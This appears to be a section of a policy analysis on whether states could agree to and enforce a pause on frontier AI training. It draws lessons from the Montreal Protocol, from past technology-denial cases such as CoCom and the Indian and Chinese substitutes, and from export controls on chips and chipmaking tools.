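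The theories differ more on chips. Vaynman and Volpe excluded microprocessors from their study as components rather than weapons, but they say most of the technologies they excluded would count as both hard to distinguish and widely used. That suggests another dead zone, if the aim is to permit civilian chips and ban military ones.

A pause would stop large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to tell military training from civilian training. They would still need to tell training from the everyday use of existing models, which can run on the same chips. If they could do that from external signs, such as how the chips are connected, the theory's first obstacle would shrink considerably. The second would remain, because a large data centre also holds customers' data and perhaps military work.

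Coe and Vaynman's account makes an agreement on chips look more feasible. They argue that producing bomb material is easier to police than assembling it into bombs, because production takes a few large plants, while assembly could happen on any military base. Frontier clusters resemble the large plants, and a check that revealed only how many chips a site had, or whether they were training a model, would resemble the sensor at the missile factory. Whether engineers can build such checks is a question for the draft agreements on AI. The theory also predicts that closed states will resist inspection more than open ones, because outsiders know less about them already. China would then find a given inspection more threatening than the United States would, even if both intended to comply.

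For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, for example by banning certain attacks but not the weapons themselves. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage was done. That would be too late for a pause meant to prevent a single irreversible breakout.

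## The Montreal Protocol: many states, few producers

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer has 198 members, more than any of the weapons treaties, and they have stopped nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered, except as ingredients for other products. It is the strongest evidence that a large number of states can cooperate. But only a few countries made these chemicals in 1987, though almost every country used them.

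### From 24 signatories to every state

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that don't burn. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys the ozone that shields people from cancer-causing ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen about 40% since the 1960s.

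In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to fight fires. Richer members had to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them by 20% by 1993 and by half by 1998 (McDonald, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a 1989 report for the US Department of Energy). The Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that one environmental lawyer thought loopholes would shrink the final cut to 35%.

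Members soon went much further, as evidence of ozone loss accumulated and substitutes appeared. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to over 90. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Benedick (2005), who was the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that more than 100 countries had ratified within six years of the start of talks.

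### The makers disagreed

In 1986 the United States and the European Economic Community made 81% of the two most common CFCs, according to industry figures collected by McDonald, which exclude the Soviet Union and China. Japan came third. In the mid-1970s, one American company, DuPont, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that producers from around the world set up joint safety tests of substitutes in 1987 and 1988, and that thirteen companies took part.

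Having few producers made the rules much easier to enforce. Most emissions came from using, testing or discarding products, and nobody could monitor every refrigerator owner. Governments therefore limited what each country made and consumed, calculating consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Proposals to regulate AI through chips rather than users follow similar reasoning.

But having few producers was not enough to bring about agreement. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The ozone hole put pressure on governments, and in 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits.

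DuPont had commercial reasons to do so. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result, while European companies kept selling. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont expected stricter rules at home and wanted limits that would also bind its rivals. International limits would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to develop and which would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs.

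Production was also becoming less concentrated. Reported output outside the United States and the European Community grew by 36% in 1987, the Soviet Union was building new plants, and a Taiwanese company planned to start production in 1989. If the original producers alone had cut back, others would probably have taken over their customers. The treaty had to attract countries that did not yet make CFCs but could learn to.

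### Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption

The treaty's minimum participation clause, in *Article 16* (United Nations Environment Programme, UNEP), required ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. The members met both conditions in time for the treaty to start on 1 January 1989.

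The requirement that ratifying parties account for two-thirds of world consumption mattered more than the requirement that there be eleven of them. Dozens of small countries could not have brought the treaty into force on their own, and it could hardly have started without both the United States and the European Community, so each could ratify knowing that it would not have to cut alone. A similar clause for a pause could require a minimum share of the world's advanced chips instead of a number of signatories, though two-thirds would be too low if a single state outside the agreement could build AI beyond the current frontier.

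A threshold can also strengthen holdouts. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had one too, but it did not put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests as a condition of joining, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

### How the trade ban changed the choice

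Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had a year from the treaty's start to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They then had to ban imports from non-members of products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. From 1993, the treaty also restricted exports to non-members. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers and suppliers as others joined.

Scott Barrett showed in a 1997 model how such a ban could support a large coalition. His earlier work had found that treaties with large gains from cooperation tend to hold only small ones. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019) gives a version of the model with five identical countries. Applied to ozone, a country earns 5 if it keeps using CFCs. If it gives them up, every country gains 2, including itself. Each country also earns 3 from every country it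 trades with. A trade ban stops trade between members and outsiders, but not within either group.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without a ban, a country always gets 3 more by staying out than by joining. With a ban, staying out is still better if two or fewer others have joined, but worse if three or more have. There are now two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins and each country gets 17, or everybody joins and each gets 22.

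In this model, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, however many there are. A large membership is therefore not an obstacle by itself, but enough countries must join to pass the tipping point. A minimum participation clause can achieve this if its threshold is at least that high. Real countries also differ in size, so a few large markets can tip the rest. This is one way concentration helps even when every country must eventually join.

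Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. When any one player could impose the linked game on the group, 19 of 20 groups tried it, and 15 of those coordinated well. When the linked game took effect only if three players committed to it, 19 groups again tried it and almost all succeeded. The threshold mattered more when trade with each partner was worth less, so that players gained by joining only if all four others joined. Fewer than half the groups then succeeded without a threshold, compared with three-quarters when four players had to commit.

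Some evidence suggests that the real treaty worked this way. Wagner (2016) used countries' ratification dates to estimate how their decisions affected one another, and found that early ratifications made others more likely to follow. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to the trade restrictions. The restrictions were probably not the only reason countries joined, since the science was also becoming firmer in those years and members were offering money.

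Barrett writes that the protocol's members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. The import ban formally applied from January 1990, when China and India had not yet joined, so he presumably means that no important country stayed out long enough to suffer much. The threat was credible because members would gain from carrying it out. Banning imports would keep CFC production from moving to countries without limits, whereas a general tariff would also have hurt the members imposing it.

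A trade ban was hard to apply to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, because a circuit board looks the same whichever solvent a factory used to clean it. The original plan included a possible ban on such products, but experts judged it impracticable and members never adopted it.

### Paying poorer states to join

Early in the talks an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Poorer countries had used few CFCs and were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The 1987 treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. In October 1989 China and India had still not joined, and McDonald reported that they were believed to be waiting to see what help they would get.

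In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to Barrett, contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, less than $150 million a year.

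In the five-country example, a payment of 3 covers the net cost of giving up CFCs. A country that received it would be indifferent between joining and staying out once two others had joined, and would prefer to join once three had. Payments therefore make the tipping point easier to reach, and the trade ban discourages countries from refusing them. Drafts of AI agreements also combine rewards and penalties for holdouts.

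### Illegal CFC-11

The worst known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make foam. Members reported no production for such uses after 2010, and emissions from old foam and appliances should have been falling. But in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* puts the rise at about 15,000 tonnes, or 30%, and concludes that only new production in violation of the treaty could explain it.

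That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified eight companies in four Chinese provinces that were using CFC-11 to make foam. Climate Home News reported the agency's estimate that up to 70% of China's rigid foam production used the chemical. In 2019 scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The region accounted for around 60% of the rise, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. The source of the remainder is unknown because monitoring stations could not detect emissions from large parts of the world.

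Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Montzka's team reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008–2012. No member imposed trade sanctions on China. The offenders seem to have been companies trying to save money, so the Chinese government had little reason to defend them.

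The episode is encouraging about compliance but less so about speed. The rise in emissions went undiscovered for six years, even though CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A covert training run leaves no such trace, and states might have only months to respond. The treaty also lets factories make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production* suggests that more of this production is going unreported, so some emissions may still be missing from the official count.

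### Why ozone was easier than AI

Companies could stop using CFCs and still make refrigerators and air conditioners. The substitutes cost much more, but CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a new appliance. Some of the largest producers also stood to profit from the change. AI developers could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but they would have no substitute for the more capable models they had agreed not to build.

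Protecting the ozone layer also had unusually large benefits relative to its cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries and were large enough to justify some influential states acting alone. That made the group privileged in Olson's sense, so the protocol is a weaker counterexample to the claim that large groups struggle to cooperate than its 198 members would suggest. No state expects to gain that much from being the only one to pause AI.

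Partial compliance was useful too. The extra CFC-11 emissions came to about 2% of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that reporting companies made in 1987, and they delayed the ozone layer's recovery without cancelling the other members' cuts. The treaty could therefore start with some countries missing and give others ten more years to comply. A pause could be as lenient with countries that lack advanced chips, but not with a state close to the frontier.

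A country that cheated on CFCs got cheaper foam but no power over its neighbours, so other governments could wait for better measurements without fearing for their security. A state that broke an AI pause might hope for a lasting military advantage, and losing some trade would matter little by comparison. Trade penalties would deter it only if they also stopped it from training the banned model, for example by cutting off chips it could not make itself.

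## Technology denial and the industries it did or did not create

Technology denial means withholding equipment or know-how from a state to keep it from gaining a capability. It is the most direct way to keep the number of frontier-capable states low. Critics argue that it backfires, because a state that cannot buy a technology builds its own, and more states end up with the capability. They tend to cite the same few successful substitutes: an Indian supercomputer, an Indian rocket engine, a Chinese supercomputer and a French satellite. In most of these cases, the work behind the substitute had begun before the refusal.

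### Two Indian substitutes

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. The US government refused to sell the model India wanted, though India later got a smaller one. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the Indian government responded in 1988 by founding C-DAC, a computing centre, to build a machine that could do more than a billion calculations a second (one gigaflop). C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

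The PARAM was a real but limited achievement. According to EncycloReader, it needed 256 processors to reach one gigaflop even in theory, and the first machine had 64. C-DAC's engineers had learned to make many ordinary processors work together, but not to make the processors themselves, which C-DAC bought from Inmos, a British chipmaker. Its later machines typically used standard components too, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. A country in that position today could train frontier models only as long as someone sold it chips.

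The rocket engine took much longer. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives more push per kilogram of fuel than other common propellants and helps a rocket lift heavy satellites into high orbits. It is hard to build because the oxygen must stay at −183 °C and the hydrogen at −253 °C while pumps spinning about 40,000 times a minute feed them to the engine, according to *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* by India's space agency, ISRO. By the mid-1980s an ISRO study group had written 15 volumes of plans for one, and in 1986 the government began funding a laboratory and a small test version, Frontline reported.

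In 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply India's space agency, ISRO, with two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make more. The United States objected that the technology could also be used in missiles. In a May 1992 statement reproduced by FAS, the State Department said that every member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restrict missile exports, considered the deal inconsistent with the group's guidelines. Russia suspended the contract in October 1993. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) argues that the regime's rules did not cover the deal, and that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine.

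Russia then agreed to sell India seven finished engines without the know-how to build them, FlightGlobal reported. ISRO began developing its own version in 1994, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India. The first one failed in flight in 2010. The next one worked on 5 January 2014, a minister confirmed in Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Technology* (2014).

Denial seems to have delayed India's entry into the small group of states able to build cryogenic rocket engines, rather than caused it. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, treats India's engine as evidence that a capable country can turn denial into a long-term advantage. But India was already developing the engine, and with Russian drawings and training it would probably have been making its own in the 1990s. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) comments that India should have reached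 this point two decades earlier. The delay did little for American security, since India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel.

### China's fastest computer

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied and the department refused (The Register, 2015). The government said it refused because the machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities," according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

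In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that ran on Chinese processors. It reached 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second) on the standard test. Jack Dongarra, an editor of the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, told the conference blog SC16 (2016) that it was 2.75 times as powerful as the previous leader, China's Tianhe-2.

The new machine appeared 14 months after the news of the ban, which is too little time to design a processor and build 40,960 of them into a computer. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* traces the chip to five years of work after an earlier Sunway computer, so the 14-month gap doesn't measure how long substitution took. It credits the ban with prompting a more concerted Chinese effort to make such chips, which would have affected later machines.

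The chip matched Intel's newest comparable processor in raw speed, but its memory was slow. By Rupp's figures, it could do 22.5 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte, compared with about 10 for Nvidia's P100. Tasks that move a lot of data would therefore leave it idle much of the time.

Tianhe-2 is a better measure of the ban's own effect. Its owners had planned to double its size in 2015 with more Intel chips, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. They fitted a Chinese accelerator instead, and the upgraded machine entered the rankings in 2018, about three years late. It still used Intel's main processors, which they had bought before the ban.

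### Satellites without American parts

In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites back under its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had acted after two American companies allegedly helped China work out why its rockets had failed. The rules made it very hard to launch any satellite with controlled American parts on a Chinese rocket, so from 2002 the French company Alcatel marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite. Alcatel's share of the satellite market rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. The American share fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05.

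American companies and officials blamed ITAR for the fall in the American share of the satellite market. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, shows why the figures don't prove this. The dot-com crash had bankrupted several American satellite operators in those years. Most studies also stop before 2009, by which time the American share was recovering, and in 2013 it reached 69% with the rules still in force. Industry figures count a satellite's price in the year of its launch, often three years or more after its sale, so the high share in 1996–98 partly reflects orders from an earlier period of ITAR control. But because of the same delay, many of the satellites counted in 2002–05, when the American share was low, were ordered soon after the 1999 change, so Hoffner's evidence doesn't rule out some effect from ITAR.

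The ITAR-free satellite also turned out to contain American parts. A State Department investigation found that suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had shipped components without the necessary licences. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, dropped the product line. Its officials blamed American attempts to bring "every satellite nut and bolt" under ITAR, as SpaceNews put it.

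France could build satellites long before 1999, so the rules did not create another capable state. They probably moved some sales from American companies to a French one for a few years. American control over small components then helped end the French product.

### Soviet computers

The longest attempt at denial was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members negotiated the lists of restricted goods in Paris.

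The Soviet Union had been building computers since the early 1950s and did not need an embargo as a reason to start, but it never caught up with the West. In the 1970s, Western experts cited by Time put Soviet computing three to ten years behind. In December 1988, the US National Research Council estimated that the gap was five to ten years in many computer technologies, according to a news report archived by SAILDART (1988).

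It is hard to say how much of this gap CoCom caused. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls and so had an obvious interest in the answer, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked." *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues instead that the Soviet Union obtained much of the forbidden technology but could not use it well. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) also puts most of the blame on failures inside the Soviet system.

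The embargo leaked. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working abroad to obtain Western technology, some 60 of them near Silicon Valley. American and West German companies helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. Members also requested thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. Japan's Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. Toshiba's machines then helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers.

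Soviet engineers copied stolen Western chip designs, but by the time a factory could make a chip, Western companies had moved on to a better one. Soviet managers had little reason to risk a new process, and there was no large consumer market to pay for the next generation of chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* repeats an anecdote about a chemical plant whose managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times anticlockwise.

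CoCom's export controls probably made the Soviet industry's problems worse, since smuggled machines came without training, spare parts or repairs. But the Soviet Union had money, excellent scientists and a strong incentive to become self-sufficient. Its failure to build a competitive industry is strong evidence that exclusion alone does not produce one.

### Chinese jet engines

The turbine blades in a modern fighter engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, with tiny channels inside for cooling air. An engineer who takes an engine apart can measure the blades but can't easily tell how to cast thousands of them without defects.

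China has wanted this knowledge for decades. In a report (available from GovInfo), a US House committee called machine tools and jet engines priority targets for Chinese acquisition and described a long dispute in Washington over exports of Garrett engines. After the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, the United States and European governments stopped selling China arms, but Russia sold it finished fighter engines. China's main domestic engine, the WS-10, dates from the 1980s. It was powering J-11B fighters by about 2010 but was unreliable for years, and it did not replace Russian engines in new J-20 fighters until around 2021.

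In *H200*, an essay also published by the Washington think tank CEPA, Lewis is generally scathing about export controls but counts those on designs for military engine components among the few successes. Lewis attributes this success to controlling know-how rather than products.

An older Chinese project suggests that the difficulty of the technology accounts for much of the delay. In 1975 Rolls-Royce licensed China to make its Spey engine and provided drawings and help. China took until about 2003 to certify a version made entirely from its own parts. Political turmoil and lack of money explain some of those 28 years, but China had the design throughout. Because China took that long even with a licence, one cannot attribute the whole wait for the WS-10 to denial.

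### Why successes mislead

Governments deny technology mostly to countries that are already trying to get it, so comparing those countries with the rest can make denial seem to help them succeed when it actually hinders them. Suppose ten countries are trying to build a technology and a hundred are not, and suppliers refuse only the ten. Eight of the ten would have succeeded with free trade, but because of the refusal only four do. Five of the other hundred also acquire it. The refused countries then succeed eight times as often as the rest (40% against 5%), even though denial halved their success rate.

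Publicity also causes successes to be overrepresented among well-known cases of technology denial. A country that builds a substitute publicises it, while a failed programme may close quietly or continue for decades without attracting attention.

The effect of denial should be judged against what the same country would have done if it could have kept buying. Imports may remove the reason to develop anything at home, or they may teach local engineers how to do it. Turkey is one of the critics' better examples. Lewis argues that it created its own drone industry because the United States refused to sell it drones, and that its drones are now cheaper than American ones and, in the view of many observers, better. But Turkish companies had been working on drones since the 1990s, and the best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, originally used an Austrian engine and a Canadian camera.

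### Studies of Chinese companies

Economists have tried to solve the comparison problem by studying companies rather than countries. The most careful evidence that denial encourages innovation comes from a study of a rule the United States introduced in 2007 to keep certain civilian goods from China's military. Officials had published a draft list of 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after reviewing their military uses, the scale of American exports and whether other countries sold them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported restricted products with companies that had imported only products from the dropped categories.

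Compared with the second group, the companies that lost access cut their imports of the restricted goods from the United States by about 90%. Their total imports of these goods fell by 55%, because they couldn't simply switch suppliers. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese companies that made the restricted goods, and could now expect more customers, filed more than four times as many patent applications in related technologies, though from a very low base, so the increase was 0.07 applications per company.

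Officials did not drop the 18 categories at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues matched companies with similar histories, patenting still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A company can also file many patents and still be unable to make the machine it used to import, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the new research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

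Studies of a harsher restriction, the Commerce Department's Entity List, point the other way. The list names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. The listed companies then filed fewer patents, and less important ones, judged by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. The effect was smaller for companies that started with more patents.

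Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that being placed on the Entity List cut Chinese companies' revenue by 58% and employment by 33%, but did not significantly affect a measure of solvency that helps predict whether a company will survive. These figures may overstate the losses, because the data don't show whether some listed companies moved business into new firms under other names.

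That fall in revenue may help explain a disagreement about research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that listing raised research intensity by 16.6% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies, with little or no benefit to innovation. If intensity means research as a share of sales, it can rise just because sales have fallen. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which matched companies over 2015–2022, found no increase in research spending or intensity. Albertson and colleagues cite several other papers that found more patenting after listing, so the question is still open.

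The results from 2007 and from the Entity List differ partly because the Entity List cut off much more. The 2007 rule took away particular products and left companies free to work with Americans on everything else. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, much as Liu and colleagues had found among domestic suppliers. This matters for the number of capable states because denial hurts the buyers of a technology but gives local suppliers customers who previously bought from abroad.

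China's 2010 limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, caused a similar reaction elsewhere. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that industries more exposed to the limits increased their rare-earth innovation and their exports. These industries could find ways to use less of the metals or use them better, which is usually easier than learning to make an advanced machine.

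None of these studies measured whether a country gained a capability it would otherwise have lacked. They make it plausible that denial can speed up development in a large economy that already has many engineers and companies in the field, but they provide little evidence about a country that has neither.

### Which targets catch up

CISSM's *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023) reviews efforts to control dangerous technologies since the Cold War and finds that their success depended partly on the type of technology and its maturity. The six cases here also differ in who bought the substitute, what the target could still get from abroad and how fast the leading technology was advancing.

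| Technology | Main buyers of the substitute | Help still available from abroad | Pace of the frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian supercomputer | Public laboratories | British processors | Fast | Useful machine in about three years |
| Indian rocket engine | One space agency | Seven Russian engines | Slow | Equivalent engine after 20 years |
| Chinese supercomputers | State computing centres | Intel chips bought earlier, for Tianhe-2 | Fast | World's fastest, from work begun before the ban |
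| "ITAR-free" satellites | Commercial operators worldwide | American components | Moderate | Sold for about a decade, then withdrawn |
| Soviet computers | The military and planned industry | Smuggled and licensed equipment | Fast | Years behind until the end |
| Chinese fighter engines | The air force | Russian engines | Slow | In the J-11B after more than 20 years, in the J-20 after more than 30 |

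State funding does not explain which projects succeeded. The Soviet and Chinese governments spent heavily on computers and jet engines for decades, while India built the PARAM with a small team. Most of these projects seem to need money, but it can't quickly replace practical experience.

Market size matters more for some technologies than others. India needed only a few rocket engines, so one agency could support the whole programme. Chipmaking needs a large market because a factory costs billions and its engineers learn by making chips in huge numbers. Soviet chipmakers lacked the consumers who paid for each new generation of chips in the West. China today has a huge domestic market, and private companies accounted for most of the increase in innovation in the 2007 study, so it is much more likely to develop a substitute chip industry than the Soviet Union was.

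Access to foreign parts best explains the quickest successes. C-DAC needed only three years because it could buy the component that was hardest to make. But buying parts abroad also left such projects at risk of being cut off. Phytium, which designed processors for Chinese supercomputers, relied on Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and TSMC stopped taking its orders after the United States put Phytium on the Entity List in 2021. Importing finished products can instead slow domestic development. Russian engines kept Chinese fighters flying, which made developing a domestic engine less urgent.

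Denial is therefore more likely to hold if it covers the parts and tools needed to build a substitute, and if every country that makes them cooperates. Goswami classifies past controls in roughly this way and rates nuclear controls as the most effective. Supercomputer controls rank lower because the supplying countries, although they dominated the key technologies, did not coordinate well enough to stop others from filling the gap.

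How fast the frontier advances matters for a pause. Soviet engineers could copy a Western computer, but it was obsolete by the time they had done so. If a control is meant to keep a state below a fixed level of capability, however, progress makes the control harder to maintain. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in their chapter on American and Russian computing in *High-Performance Computing*, point out that leading-edge machines become mainstream products within a few years, which limits how long governments can control them.

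Under a pause, excluded states would be working towards a fixed target, as India was with the rocket engine, and their chips would not need to be as good as the ones they were refused. As better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach the paused level, a country with mediocre chips could train a model at that level long before it could match the best chips. Denial could still keep the number of capable states low during a pause of a few years, but a longer pause would also have to limit research into training methods that need less compute.

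## Cutting off chips and chipmaking tools to enforce a pause

If a coalition of states paused frontier AI and another state refused, the coalition could try to stop the holdout from getting chips. At some steps in making an AI chip, one or two companies do nearly all the world's work. Each such step is a chokepoint, because those companies or their governments can cut everyone else off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives this concentration as a reason to govern AI through computing power, as does Egan.

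### From a design to a working chip

| Step | What happens | Main companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out a processor with billions of transistors | Nvidia | United States |
| Lithography | A machine prints the circuit pattern on a silicon disc with light | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other tools | Machines coat, etch, clean and measure the disc | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
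| Fabrication | A factory uses all these machines to build the processor in layers | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Factories stack memory chips that feed data to the processor | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | A factory joins the processor and memory on a shared base | TSMC | Taiwan |

Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns on chips. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which prints coarser patterns. ASML makes most of these too, but Japan's Nikon also sells some. Memory is another chokepoint, because processors sit idle when memory can't supply data fast enough, and only three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

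### How many governments must agree

Five governments have authority over these steps: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A coalition would not always need all five, because a chip has to pass through every step and blocking one step is enough. But if several companies can perform that step, all of them have to refuse.

The number of governments needed therefore depends on what the holdout can make for itself. A country with no chip industry needs finished chips, and the United States could stop most sales on its own because American companies design most of the chips. A country that makes its own processors may still need extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands could withhold alone, or high-bandwidth memory, which South Korea and the United States would have to withhold together. China would also have to cooperate, since Huawei could otherwise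 sell chips to the holdout. The nuclear suppliers faced the same problem each time another country learned to make nuclear equipment.

American law reduces the number of governments that have to agree to a cutoff. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule applies to processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. The US government used it in December 2024 to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

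The Dutch and Japanese governments joined American controls on chipmaking tools after months of American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them. The rules immediately stopped American toolmakers from selling the restricted tools to China, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could keep selling many of their machines. (The Netherlands had withheld permission to export extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, also under American pressure.) In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on the better deep ultraviolet machines followed in September. Neither government named China in its rules.

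The United States could have restricted ASML's exports without Dutch agreement, because the company's machines contain American parts. In October 2023 it extended its own export rules to some older ASML models. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later and kept the restriction.

It took eleven months to get two close allies to join the controls, and Chinese factories stocked up on chipmaking tools in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. A coalition that began negotiating a cut-off only after a breakout would probably miss its response window, so the suppliers would need to agree in advance on what would trigger a cut-off.

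### Four things to withhold

The simplest measure is to stop delivering new chips. This takes effect as soon as existing orders and smuggled supplies run out, but it leaves the holdout with the chips it already has.

Withholding chipmaking tools affects only a holdout that has chip factories, and it works slowly because installed machines keep running. Withholding servicing works faster, because lithography machines need spare parts, software updates and regular maintenance by the manufacturer's engineers. The October 2022 rules also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories, and American toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory company YMTC within days. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan.

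The fourth measure is to bar remote access. A company can rent chips in another country and train a model over the internet without importing anything. If the data centre is in a coalition state, its government can order it to stop serving the customer. Only this measure immediately reduces the computing power a holdout already uses.

### A cut-off leaves the stock

The main limit of a cut-off is that it stops new supplies but doesn't remove the chips a state already has. In theory, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Large training runs achieve around 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate per chip, a thousand H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

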